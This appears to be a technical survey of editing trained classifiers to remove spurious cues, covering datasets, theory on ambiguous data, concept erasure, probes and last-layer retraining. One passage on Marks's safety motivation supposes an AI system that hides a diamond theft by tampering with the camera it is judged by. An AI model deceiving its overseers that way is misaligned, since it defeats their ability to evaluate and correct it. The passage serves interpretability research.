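# Removing spurious cues from trained classifiers by editing their interpreted features

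## The problem and the three kinds of edit

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs by the animal in them or biographies by the subject's profession. It learns from labelled examples, and it can score well on them by relying on something that merely tends to occur with the right answer. Researchers call this a spurious correlation. One line of work tries to remove the reliance after training by changing a small part of the network.

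In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using a training set in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Classifying by profession and classifying by gender both fit the training labels perfectly, so the labels cannot show which rule the classifier learned. The researchers then tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier had mostly learned gender, as its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time.

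Profession here is the *intended feature*, the property of the input that the classifier is supposed to use (many papers say "core feature"). Gender is the *spurious cue*: it goes with the label in the training data, but the classifier is not supposed to use it. A *group* is the set of examples that share one combination of label and cue value, so female professors are one group and male nurses another. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

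$$\min_{(y,a)} \Pr(\text{prediction} = y \mid \text{label } y, \text{ cue value } a)$$

For the biographies classifier it was 24.4%. The average of 61.9% doesn't show how widely error rates differ between groups. With four groups of equal size and two possible answers, the two averages imply about 99% accuracy where gender and profession are paired as they were in training, and about 25% where they aren't, which is well below chance.

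*Ambiguous data* are labelled examples on which the intended feature and the spurious cue always agree, like the training set above. *Disambiguating data* are labelled examples on which they disagree, such as a female professor with the label "professor". The two rules give different answers on an unlabelled biography of a female professor, but only the label shows which answer is right.

### Three datasets

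*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of the same name, with 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The biographies come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The first sentence of each one names the occupation, so the researchers removed it and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred gender from pronouns and acknowledge that treating it as binary is a simplification. The full dataset is skewed by gender but not ambiguous. For example, women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion, and the paper's simplest classifier correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Marks and colleagues made their ambiguous version by removing the female professors and the male nurses.

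One obvious remedy, deleting the words that give gender away, leaves a fair amount of the cue behind. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", then trained new models to predict gender from the remaining text, on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. A model given only which words occurred was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%, where chance is 50%. Words like "women", "husband" and "mother" carried part of the signal. The remaining signal is one reason to look for the cue inside the network.

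Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious cue is whether the background shows water or land. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. The training set has 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the same counts but assigns them to the wrong groups. Sagawa and colleagues state that the 56 are waterbirds on land, which determines the groups for the other three counts.

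CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. Here the label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the cue is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, only 1,387, about 1%, show blond men. Dark-haired women make up 44%, dark-haired men 41% and blond women 14%. Gender is a weaker kind of cue than the one in the biographies, because dark hair is more common in both sexes and so gender alone never makes "blond" the more likely answer. It only biases the classifier against labelling men as blond.

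Ordinary training does badly on the rare groups of both image datasets. Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracies of only 60.0% and 41.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues, who used the same type of network, report worst-group accuracies of 74.9% and 46.9% before any editing. The Waterbirds baselines differ by about 15 points, so improvements reported in different papers can't be compared directly. Neither training set is ambiguous. Waterbirds, for example, contains 240 images in which bird and background disagree, so methods tested on it have some disambiguating data to learn from, even if those images aren't labeled as such.

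### What each edit changes

Most classifiers of this kind have two parts. A long stack of layers turns the input into a list of numbers $h$, its activations, and then a last layer turns those numbers into one score per category by taking weighted sums:

$$\text{scores} = W h + c$$

Whatever the network has worked out about the input has to pass through $h$ to affect the answer.

*Last-layer retraining* keeps everything that computes $h$ fixed and fits a new $W$ and $c$. Kirichenko and colleagues, who call their version deep feature reweighting, argue that a network trained on skewed data often represents the bird as well as the background, but errs because its last layer puts large weights on the background. If so, only the weights need to change, and they can be fitted very quickly by logistic regression. But Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new layer on a small set in which all the groups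 are equally common, so much of that set must consist of labelled disambiguating examples.

To remove or edit a named concept, one first has to locate it. A *concept direction* is a direction in the activations that tracks a human-named property: the component of $h$ along it is high for biographies of women, say, and low for biographies of men. If $v$ is a vector of length one in that direction, the simplest edit subtracts the component and passes on

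$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Other directions may still carry traces of the same property, so *concept erasure* changes the activations until a classifier, usually a linear one, can no longer predict the property from them. This edit requires knowing what the cue is and having examples in which it varies separately from the label. If all the women in the examples are nurses and all the men are professors, the direction from men to women is also the direction from professors to nurses, and subtracting it removes information about both gender and profession.

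Editing with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't require a name in advance. An SAE is a second model, which learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. For an activation vector $x$, Marks and colleagues write

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

The $v_i$ are the learned directions, each of length one. The strength of direction $i$ on this input is $f_i(x)$, which is zero for nearly all directions. The constant $b$ is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both the error and the total strength of the directions, and the second penalty keeps the number of nonzero terms small. One direction together with its strength is an *SAE feature*. Marks and colleagues gave their autoencoders 64 times as many features as the activation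 has dimensions. To work out what a feature stands for, a person reads the passages on which it is most active and looks at the words it makes the language model more likely to produce.

To make the edit, someone estimates which features most affect the classifier's output on the training examples, inspects those features, and marks the ones that are irrelevant to the task. They then *ablate* each marked feature by setting it to zero or to its average, so that later computation cannot use its variation. Optionally, they refit the classifier on the original training data. Marks and colleagues call their version of this procedure SHIFT. Ablation leaves everything unmarked unchanged, including the error $\varepsilon(x)$ and any part of the cue it contains. In the small language model Marks and colleagues used, the error made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

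These edits are mechanically similar. Subtracting the component of $h$ along a concept direction $v$ gives exactly the same scores as changing the last layer's weights from $W$ to $W - Wvv^{\top}$, because $W(h - (v \cdot h)v) = (W - Wvv^{\top})h$. The edits differ more in what a person has to know to choose them.

### Three jobs for a test

An *intended-behaviour test* is a held-out set of disambiguating data that someone uses to choose, tune or check an edit. A method that doesn't use the test for one of these three jobs often uses it for another.

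One job is finding the cue. Breaking accuracy down by group would reveal a classifier's reliance on the background, but only someone who already suspects the background can form those groups. In most benchmark work, the researchers know the cue because they chose it themselves. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, say they define their groups from prior knowledge of the spurious correlation. Their method trains the whole network to minimise the loss on its worst group, and it got most of its benefit even from an approximate guess at the cue. In a side experiment on CelebA, they replaced the gender attribute with "wearing lipstick" and added four distractors, including eyeglasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using gender itself and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same strong regularisation.

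Each edit also needs a strength, such as how hard to regularise the new last layer, how many directions to subtract, or how many features to ablate. Too weak an edit leaves the cue in place, and too strong an edit damages the intended feature. The usual practice is to try several settings and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires labelled disambiguating data. Kirichenko and colleagues remarked in 2022 that virtually all methods in the field tune on group-labelled data, even those that make no explicit use of groups in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses worst-group validation accuracy to choose both the settings and when to stop training.

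On Waterbirds, this practice helps a method more than it might seem to, because Sagawa and colleagues split the birds of each kind evenly between land and water in the validation set, although the training set is heavily skewed. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 validation images. If waterbirds are as common there as in training, roughly 140 of those images show a waterbird on land, against 56 in the entire training set. A random sample of the training data of the same size would contain about 14. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a real validation set might well be such a sample, and that tuning on it would probably be harder and noisier. Results that depend on the balanced set are weak evidence of how the same method would do without one.

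The remaining step is to check whether the edit worked. The only direct way is to score the edited classifier on disambiguating examples. Researchers keep a balanced test set for this purpose, and the 24.4% above comes from one. That is a valid measurement, but a practitioner who had only the ambiguous data couldn't make it, and would have to decide on other grounds whether to trust the edit. Researchers can also end up tuning on the test set, for example by comparing ten versions of an edit on it and reporting the best one.

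The later sections therefore describe what each experiment's researchers knew when they found the cue, when they set the strength of the edit, and when they measured the result. Some papers also include a *skyline*, a comparison method that is allowed to use information the tested method cannot. For instance, Marks and colleagues let one of their skylines use the balanced set to pick which features to ablate.

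### Classifiers that behave identically

*Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (Marks, 2024), a post that accompanied the biographies experiment, poses a general version of the problem in which there are no disambiguating labels at all. Two classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if $C_1(x) = C_2(x)$ for every $x$ in the set. The solver is given a task described in words, such as sorting biographies by profession, and two classifiers, one that performs the task and one that performs a different, possibly closely related, task. The classifiers are behaviourally identical on a restricted, ambiguous portion of the inputs. The solver may draw examples from that portion and inspect the internal activations of both networks, and must then say which classifier is more accurate on the task as a whole. The solver may not use labelled examples on which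 the classifiers disagree, since these would reveal the answer.

In the hard version, the solver has no task inputs on which the classifiers disagree. In the relaxed version, the solver has such inputs but no labels for them. For the biographies, this would mean having unlabelled texts, some of them about female professors. The solver could see that the two classifiers disagreed on a text but not know which was right. An earlier method, *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), learns several classifiers that all fit the training labels but differ on unlabelled inputs from the target setting. It then chooses among them using a few labels from that setting, which Marks does not allow.

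He would rather see progress on the hard version, because he doubts that large samples from outside the ambiguous portion will be available in practice. The boundary is a little blurry, though, because he permits general unlabelled text. In the biographies experiment, the researchers interpreted SAE features with the help of The Pile, a large and varied text collection that presumably mentions many female professors. Marks and colleagues stress that they used no additional labels and no additional biographies from the dataset. Their experiment therefore strictly meets the definition of the hard version, even if the text they read included cases that break the link between gender and profession. Using The Pile probably made little difference here, since a feature that responds to "she" and "her" is easy enough to recognise from the nurses' biographies alone. It might matter more with a subtler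 cue.

Marks poses the problem out of a concern for AI safety. Developers judge AI systems largely by whether human evaluators approve of their behavior, and a bad system may earn the same approval as a good one. He gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond and is scored on whether the diamond still appears on camera. A system that hides a theft by tampering with the camera scores as well as one that prevents the theft. If nobody can tell the two apart by their outputs, only their internal computation is left to examine. Classifiers offer an exact version of this problem because two of them can give identical answers, which even the most observant evaluator could not tell apart.

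Marks doesn't claim that the biographies result extends that far. Suppose one classifier judges statements by whether they are true and another by whether clever people believe them. He expects that a person reading the features would find "true" and "believed by clever people" about as hard to tell apart as the classifiers themselves. If so, the method would move the problem from comparing the classifiers to interpreting their features, without solving it.

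An opposing rule of thumb holds that ordinary training can fix any fault that people can observe in a model's behaviour. Given inputs and a way to judge the outputs, training is extremely good at producing the desired behaviour. For the biographies, this would mean finding and labelling some examples of female professors and male nurses, then training again, without anyone having to read a feature. Kirichenko and colleagues argue more narrowly that practitioners with group-labelled data should use it to find a better model instead of only tuning with it. So if someone tunes a concept edit or an SAE ablation on disambiguating labels, they should compare it with a last layer refitted on those same labels, not just with the unedited classifier.

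The rule has less force when the data are impractical to collect. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Zech and colleagues that networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. Marks and colleagues cite the same work to illustrate that inputs of different classes may come from different sources. If every pneumonia scan came from one hospital and every healthy scan from another, collecting disambiguating examples could mean moving sick patients between hospitals. It would then hardly be feasible to retrain on better data or to measure the worst-group accuracy of an edited classifier.

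## Theory: what an edit can achieve and what ambiguous data cannot decide

A classifier with only two inputs is enough to show why ambiguous data help so little in choosing an edit. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, analyse one. Let the label $y$ and the cue value $a$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the network supply two numbers with independent Gaussian noise of variance one:

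$$z_{\text{cue}} \sim \mathcal N(2a,\,1), \qquad z_{\text{int}} \sim \mathcal N(y,\,1)$$

The cue is the easier feature to read, because its average lies two standard deviations from zero and that of the intended feature only one. A linear classifier answers with the sign of $w_{\text{cue}} z_{\text{cue}} + w_{\text{int}} z_{\text{int}}$. Its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_{\text{int}} + 2w_{\text{cue}}}{\lVert w\rVert}\right) \text{ where cue and label agree,} \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_{\text{int}} - 2w_{\text{cue}}}{\lVert w\rVert}\right) \text{ where they disagree,}$$

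where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

On ambiguous data $a$ always equals $y$, and the best linear classifier weights the features in proportion to their averages, so the cue gets twice the weight of the intended feature. Its accuracy is $\Phi(5/\sqrt5)$, about 98.7%, where cue and label agree, and $\Phi(-3/\sqrt5)$, about 9%, where they disagree. If the classifier is refit on balanced data, with all four groups equally common, the cue carries no information about the label, so its weight falls to zero and accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, in every group. Garg and colleagues prove that no linear classifier has higher worst-group accuracy. For general weights, the smaller of the two arguments of $\Phi$ is $(w_{\text{int}} - 2|w_{\text{cue}}|)/\lVert w\rVert$, which never exceeds 1 and reaches 1 only when the cue weight is zero.

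The table shows what happens in between, with the weight on the intended feature fixed at 1.

| Weight on the cue | Accuracy where cue and label agree | Accuracy where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (fitted to ambiguous data) | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| 0 (fitted to balanced data) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| −0.5 | 50.0% | 96.3% |

Someone with only ambiguous validation data can measure only the middle column. Every step towards the correct edit lowers that accuracy, and the complete edit multiplies the error rate by about twelve, so anyone who picks the version with the best validation accuracy will reject it. Nothing in the column marks zero as the place to stop either, because accuracy falls smoothly through 84.1% at that point and continues down to 50%.

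Accepting any edit that lowers validation accuracy only slightly can mean deleting the wrong feature. In this classifier, deleting the *intended* feature lowers accuracy on ambiguous data by only one point, from 98.7% to 97.7%, while deleting the cue lowers it by 14.6 points. The size of these drops depends on the chosen averages. If the intended feature's average were 3 instead of 1, deleting the cue would lower ambiguous accuracy from 99.98% to 99.87%. Most people would tolerate that drop, but they would be accepting the edit despite the validation score.

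Adding a few validation examples where cue and label disagree doesn't fix this if the criterion is average accuracy. The refitted classifier has the higher average only once cue and label disagree on more than about 16% of the validation examples. At 5%, the share in the Waterbirds training set, the classifier that relies on the cue still has the higher average, 94.2% to 84.1%. Worst-group accuracy would rank the two correctly, but computing it requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

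### Classifiers that agree on every label

In the Gaussian example the two classifiers disagree on some ambiguous inputs because of the noise, and validation favours the wrong one. The biographies are closer to a case of exact agreement, in which validation favours neither. Suppose $f$ and $g$ are behaviourally identical on the labelled examples. Any measure built on outputs and labels has the form

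$$M\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n);\; y_1,\dots,y_n\big)$$

and replacing $f$ by $g$ changes none of its arguments. Accuracy, average loss and calibration are all measures of this kind, and so is anything else that someone might compute from the same ingredients. Collecting more examples of the same sort doesn't help either.

Group labels add no information when every professor in the data is a man and every nurse is a woman. Two of the four groups are then empty, and the worst-group accuracy over the other two is the lower of the two class accuracies. A classifier that identifies profession perfectly and one that identifies gender perfectly both score 100%.

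Some methods avoid group labels by guessing the groups from the classifier's mistakes. Garg and colleagues route misclassified training examples into separate branches of a tree-shaped classifier, on the assumption that a briefly trained network mostly follows the cue. Say the network's answer matches the cue with probability $1-\epsilon$, and the cue matches the label with probability $\rho$. By Bayes' rule, the share of mistakes on which cue and label disagree is

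$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$ this comes to about 72%, a useful concentration given that such examples make up 5% of the data. At $\rho = 0.99$ it is 33%, at $\rho = 0.999$ under 5%, and at $\rho = 1$ the mistakes are only noise. So this approach doesn't need group labels, but it still needs labelled disambiguating examples in the training set.

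Without such examples, the choice between $f$ and $g$ has to depend on something other than the labels, which can be a learning bias, unlabelled data, or the judgement of a person who knows the task. A learning bias is a tendency of the training procedure to end up with one of the rules that fit rather than another. Unlabelled data may show where the rules disagree or how the two features vary when they occur apart, but not which rule is right. The argument above does not apply to methods that look inside the network, since activations are not outputs, but somebody still needs a reason to prefer one internal computation to another.

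### Whether the intended feature survives training

Refitting the last layer is useful only if the frozen layers still compute the intended feature. The Gaussian example assumes that they do. For trained networks, *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) cites several empirical papers in which networks trained on spuriously correlated data tended to learn both the intended and the spurious feature. This tendency might not hold when the correlation is extreme.

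LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a case simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two entries, $y = -x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ exactly when they differ. Neither entry predicts the label by itself, so a linear classifier can't compute the label. The third entry is the spurious cue. It equals the label on a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples, and a single weight is enough to read it. All other entries are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers from scratch, adjusting the weights after each small batch of examples.

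Their theorem covers the near-ambiguous case, in which $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. With high probability, accuracy then tends to 100% on examples where the cue agrees with the label and to 0% on examples where it disagrees. The training run is about as long as Margalit Glasgow's earlier work showed is enough for the same type of network to learn XOR without a cue.

The proof also shows how the cue outgrows the XOR feature. After a very short initial phase, the cue weight of each hidden unit has the same sign as the unit's output weight, and from then on the cue weight grows exponentially. The XOR feature grows at a comparable multiplicative rate, but its head start is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Once the network is confident on the large majority of examples, where the cue is right, those examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the XOR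 feature nearly stops growing. By the end, its weights exceed their small initial size by at most a factor polynomial in $\log d$. LaBonte and Muthukumar don't analyse last-layer retraining in this regime, but the bound suggests that a new last layer would have very little of the intended feature to reweight.

When $\lambda$ stays constant as $d$ grows, the first phase of the proof still holds but the second doesn't, so they relied on simulations with $d = 100$ and networks of ten or fifty hidden units. For large enough $\lambda$, the cue weights first rose and then fell, but the network never fully lost the cue. In the ten-unit runs, several units learned XOR around step 500. The network ended up with the two features in disjoint subnetworks, where units with large XOR weights had small cue weights and vice versa.

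They also prove a lemma for an idealised single unit, in which the intended feature overtakes the cue after a time inversely proportional to

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This rate is about 0.28 when 5% of the examples disagree, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%, and it goes to zero as the data become fully ambiguous. The lemma does not account for how the growing XOR feature affects the network's confidence, and the result has not yet been proved for whole networks.

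LaBonte and Muthukumar write that the disjoint subnetworks justify the assumption behind Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining. That seems too strong for an observation made on tiny networks with artificial inputs. The simulations agree with the assumption when disagreeing examples are reasonably common, but the theorem suggests the opposite when they are very rare. The theorem also concerns a network trained from scratch. A network pretrained on broader data may have the intended feature before it is trained on the skewed labels, which makes it less puzzling that the feature could survive.

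### Erasing a concept that is tied to the label

Concept erasure runs into ambiguity even if the intended feature is intact, because someone has to estimate from examples what the cue looks like in the activations. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when a linear classifier can't recover a concept. Write $X$ for the activations and $Z$ for the concept. No linear predictor of $Z$ beats the best constant answer, under any convex loss, if and only if

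$$\Sigma_{XZ} = \operatorname{Cov}(X, Z) = 0$$

which is equivalent to the average activation being the same for every value of $Z$. One direction of the proof is short. The average score of a linear predictor over a class is its score at the class's average activation, and for a convex loss the average loss is at least the loss at the average score. If all classes share one average activation, the predictor can therefore do no better than a constant. In the other direction, if a constant is already optimal for the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the weights must vanish there, and this forces the averages to coincide.

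The restriction to convex losses matters a little. Suppose the activation is always 0 in one group, and in the other it is $+1$ nine times out of ten and $-9$ otherwise. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression returns a constant, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. A nonlinear classifier may do even better.

An edit of the form $r(x) = Px + b$ changes the activations' covariance with the concept from $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to $P\Sigma_{XZ}$, so it succeeds exactly when $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Many matrices $P$ satisfy this condition, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. It rescales the activations to have equal variance in all directions, finds the part correlated with the concept, undoes the rescaling on that part, and subtracts it from the original activations.

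Now suppose that the cue equals the label on all the available data, so $Z = Y$. Then $\Sigma_{XZ} = \Sigma_{XY}$, and $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ implies $P\Sigma_{XY} = 0$. By the theorem, no linear predictor fitted to the edited activations can beat a constant at predicting the label. The edit has removed the intended signal along with the cue, and a last layer refitted on that data is at chance. This holds for every affine edit that achieves the goal, so choosing a different $P$ does not help.

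In the Gaussian example, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ computed on ambiguous data lies along $(2, 1)$. Erasing that direction leaves a single coordinate proportional to $-z_{\text{cue}} + 2z_{\text{int}}$, which is pure noise on ambiguous examples but separates the classes very well on disagreeing ones, as the last row of the table shows. If the classifier is refit on ambiguous data, noise alone determines the sign of its weight, so accuracy on the disagreeing groups would be either 96.3% or 3.7%, with roughly equal probability.

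The trouble starts well before the correlation is perfect. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measure the association between a binary label and a binary cue by the difference

$$\beta = \Pr(y=1 \mid \text{cue present}) - \Pr(y=1 \mid \text{cue absent})$$

If a linear score's average depends only on the label and differs by $\delta$ between the two classes, then its averages with and without the cue differ by $\beta\delta$. Erasure forces that difference to zero. So if $\beta$ isn't zero, either $\delta$ is zero and the score is useless for the task, or the score's average must differ *within* a class between examples with and without the cue, in the direction that cancels the cue's association with the label.

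The Gaussian example shows how large this overcorrection can be. When cue and label agree on 95% of the examples, $\beta$ is 0.9 and the erased direction is $(2, 0.9)$. The one remaining coordinate gives the cue a weight of $-0.45$ for each unit of weight on the intended feature. Accuracy is then 95.8% where cue and label disagree but only 53.6% where they agree. Erasure gives the desired 84.1% everywhere only if $\beta$ is zero. Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, and other features can compensate for part of the loss, so these figures show the direction of the error but not its likely size.

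He and colleagues propose erasing the covariance between the activations and the cue within each class separately. In the Gaussian example, that covariance points only along the cue, and removing it gives 84.1% in every group for any $\beta$ below 1. The method needs examples from all four groups, labelled for both the task and the cue. On fully ambiguous data, the cue doesn't vary within a class, so the covariance is zero in both classes and there would be nothing to remove.

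*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which He and colleagues call SPLINCE. The method adds the condition $P\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}$, so the edit removes the activations' covariance with the cue but keeps their covariance with the label. The theorem assumes that the two covariances do not overlap after rescaling. If the cue equals the label, the covariances are identical, and $P$ would have to both erase and preserve the same vector.

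Holstege and colleagues prove that, if the last layer is refitted without regularisation, SPLICE gives the same predictions as any other projection that removes the same subspace, because an invertible linear map connects the two sets of edited activations. In the 95% example, SPLICE would therefore give the same 53.6% and 95.8%. They expect SPLICE to help if the refit uses regularisation or if the last layer is left unchanged.

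One way around this problem is to estimate the cue's direction on different data. For example, one could compute $\Sigma_{XZ}$ on gender-labelled texts in which gender and profession vary independently, then apply the resulting edit to the biographies classifier. This requires no profession labels, but it assumes that gender has roughly the same direction in both collections.

### Why probes are an unreliable guide

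Before LEACE, researchers usually located a concept with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict it from the activations. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats until no linear probe can predict the concept. Adversarial methods train the network and a probe against each other. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that both approaches fail because the probe picks up features belonging to the main task.

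This is easy to see when those features help the probe. In the ambiguous Gaussian example, a probe for the cue has the same training labels as the task classifier, so it learns the same 2-to-1 weights, about 27 degrees away from the cue's axis. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe that maximises the margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples) can put weight on the task features even when the cue's features alone predict the cue perfectly and the two sets of features occupy separate coordinates. Only the nearest examples determine the margin. If the task features happen to line up with the cue label on those examples, putting weight on them widens the margin, even though accuracy was already 100%.

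When INLP projects out a tilted direction, its later steps can't undo the damage. The first step mixes task and cue features, so a classifier that used only profession may come to depend on gender. Further steps shrink the activations until no information is left. For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues construct one encoder that keeps the cue and one that removes it, and show that a probe can have the same accuracy on both. The encoder that keeps the cue even gives the main task a larger margin. A probe's failure to detect the cue is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has stopped using it.

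They tested this on classifiers that had never used the cue, which a removal method should leave unchanged. They chose the cues themselves, including negation words in a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, and the race of a tweet's author in a sentiment task. To build these classifiers, they trained on examples that all had the same value of the cue but included both labels, so they relied on disambiguating data from the start. They then ran INLP with the task classifier's last layer frozen.

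On the contradiction task, INLP eventually reduced the clean classifier to random guessing at every nonzero correlation tested. On two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping as soon as task accuracy drops, a rule from earlier work, did not solve the problem. In an artificial task where sentence length was the cue and agreed with the label 80% of the time, accuracy dropped at iteration 27. By then, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the edit.

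These results also undermine a common test for *whether* a classifier uses a cue, which is to remove the cue and see if accuracy falls. Here accuracy fell although the classifier had never used it. As a better measure, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score,

$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of } f \text{ on disagreeing examples}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on them}}\,\right|$$

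For the Gaussian classifier fitted to ambiguous data, the value would be $1 - 9.0/84.1$, or about 0.89. Both the numerator and the clean classifier require labelled disambiguating examples, so someone with only ambiguous data can't compute it.

The theorems assume frozen features, neatly separated coordinates and margin-maximising probes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the frozen features as a limitation, and they only conjecture that other probe-based methods fail in the same way. The experiments make none of these assumptions, so they are stronger evidence than the theorems alone.

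Later work mostly accepts the diagnosis and tries to estimate the cue better. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* cites Kumar and colleagues for the loss of task information and estimates the cue's directions jointly with those of the main task. LEACE avoids the cumulative damage by replacing the series of trained probes with a single calculation, but the covariance it removes still tilts towards the intended feature whenever cue and label are associated. Holstege and colleagues also cite Kumar and colleagues' 2022 result, and observe that several earlier attempts to spare task information gave up the guarantee that a linear classifier can't recover the concept.

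Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, drop probes. They estimate how much changing an attribute of the input would change the label, then train the classifier so that its predictions change by the same amount, which should be zero for a spurious cue. They state that this requires extra information. If the label depends only on the input itself, as when annotators read a text and label it, one needs to know how inputs would look with the attribute changed. In another of their causal models, one instead needs to observe every attribute that truly affects the label.

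On fully ambiguous data the first condition isn't quite enough, because the calculation needs both the changed inputs and the probability of each label given the input. Rewriting a male professor's biography with female pronouns is simple, but the training data contain no female professors from which to estimate that probability. An annotator could label the rewritten text, but that would amount to collecting disambiguating data.

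### What each edit adds to the labels

Last-layer retraining on a group-balanced set needs none of the three outside sources, because the labels in that set already show which feature is intended. On ambiguous data, the choice between features depends only on a learning bias. In the Gaussian example, the refit returns the same 2-to-1 weights. Penalizing the squared size of the weights shrinks both but keeps their ratio, while penalizing their absolute size drops the intended feature first because it is weaker. The bias could favour the intended feature in a task where that feature was the stronger signal, but ambiguous data wouldn't show whether this was the case.

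Editing a named concept relies on human judgement to name the cue, in addition to the cue labels.

Sparse-autoencoder editing combines unlabelled data with human judgement. The unlabelled data affect whether the autoencoder separates the features. If it were trained on ambiguous examples alone, it could reconstruct the average activation $(2, 1)$ using one direction for each feature, with strengths 2 and 1 and a total of 3, or a single combined direction with strength $\sqrt5$, about 2.24. A penalty on total strength favours the combined direction, and switching that off would delete both features, just as erasure does. Training on broader text, in which the two features also occur apart, favours separate directions because the combined one reconstructs $(2, 0)$ badly. A person must then inspect the separate features and decide which of them the task is about.

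That decision doesn't ensure that the chosen features contain the whole cue. If ablation removes only half of the cue's component in the Gaussian example, the effective cue weight falls from 2 to 1. Accuracy on ambiguous data falls only from 98.7% to 98.3%, so the edit appears to do little harm, but accuracy on the disagreeing groups is just 24%. Refitting the last layer on the ambiguous data would then undo even that gain, because halving the component also halves its noise, and the refit can restore the original classifier exactly by doubling the weight.

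## Experiments on retraining the last layer

If refitting the last layer on ambiguous data only restores the old classifier, the outcome depends on what else the refitting data contain. The best-known version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), uses a set in which all groups are equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues carry it out in five steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the skewed training data.
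2. Freeze everything below the last layer, and compute the activations $h$ for a held-out set with group labels.
3. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others. Rescale each activation to mean zero and variance one.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

$$\min_{W,c}\; \sum_i \ell(Wh_i + c,\; y_i) + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_1$$

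5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with fresh random draws, and average the resulting weights.

The held-out set is each benchmark's usual validation set. Its smallest group has 133 images on Waterbirds and 182 on CelebA, so the balanced sets contain 532 and 728 images respectively. The network is a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, and it passes 2,048 activations to its last layer. Because there are more activations than examples, a fit without a penalty would be badly underdetermined. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.

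To choose $\lambda$, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer on half of the validation set at seven strengths, keep the strength with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refit on the whole set. They therefore use labelled disambiguating examples both to fit the new layer and to choose the strength of the edit. They did not have to find the cue, because it is already known for these benchmarks.

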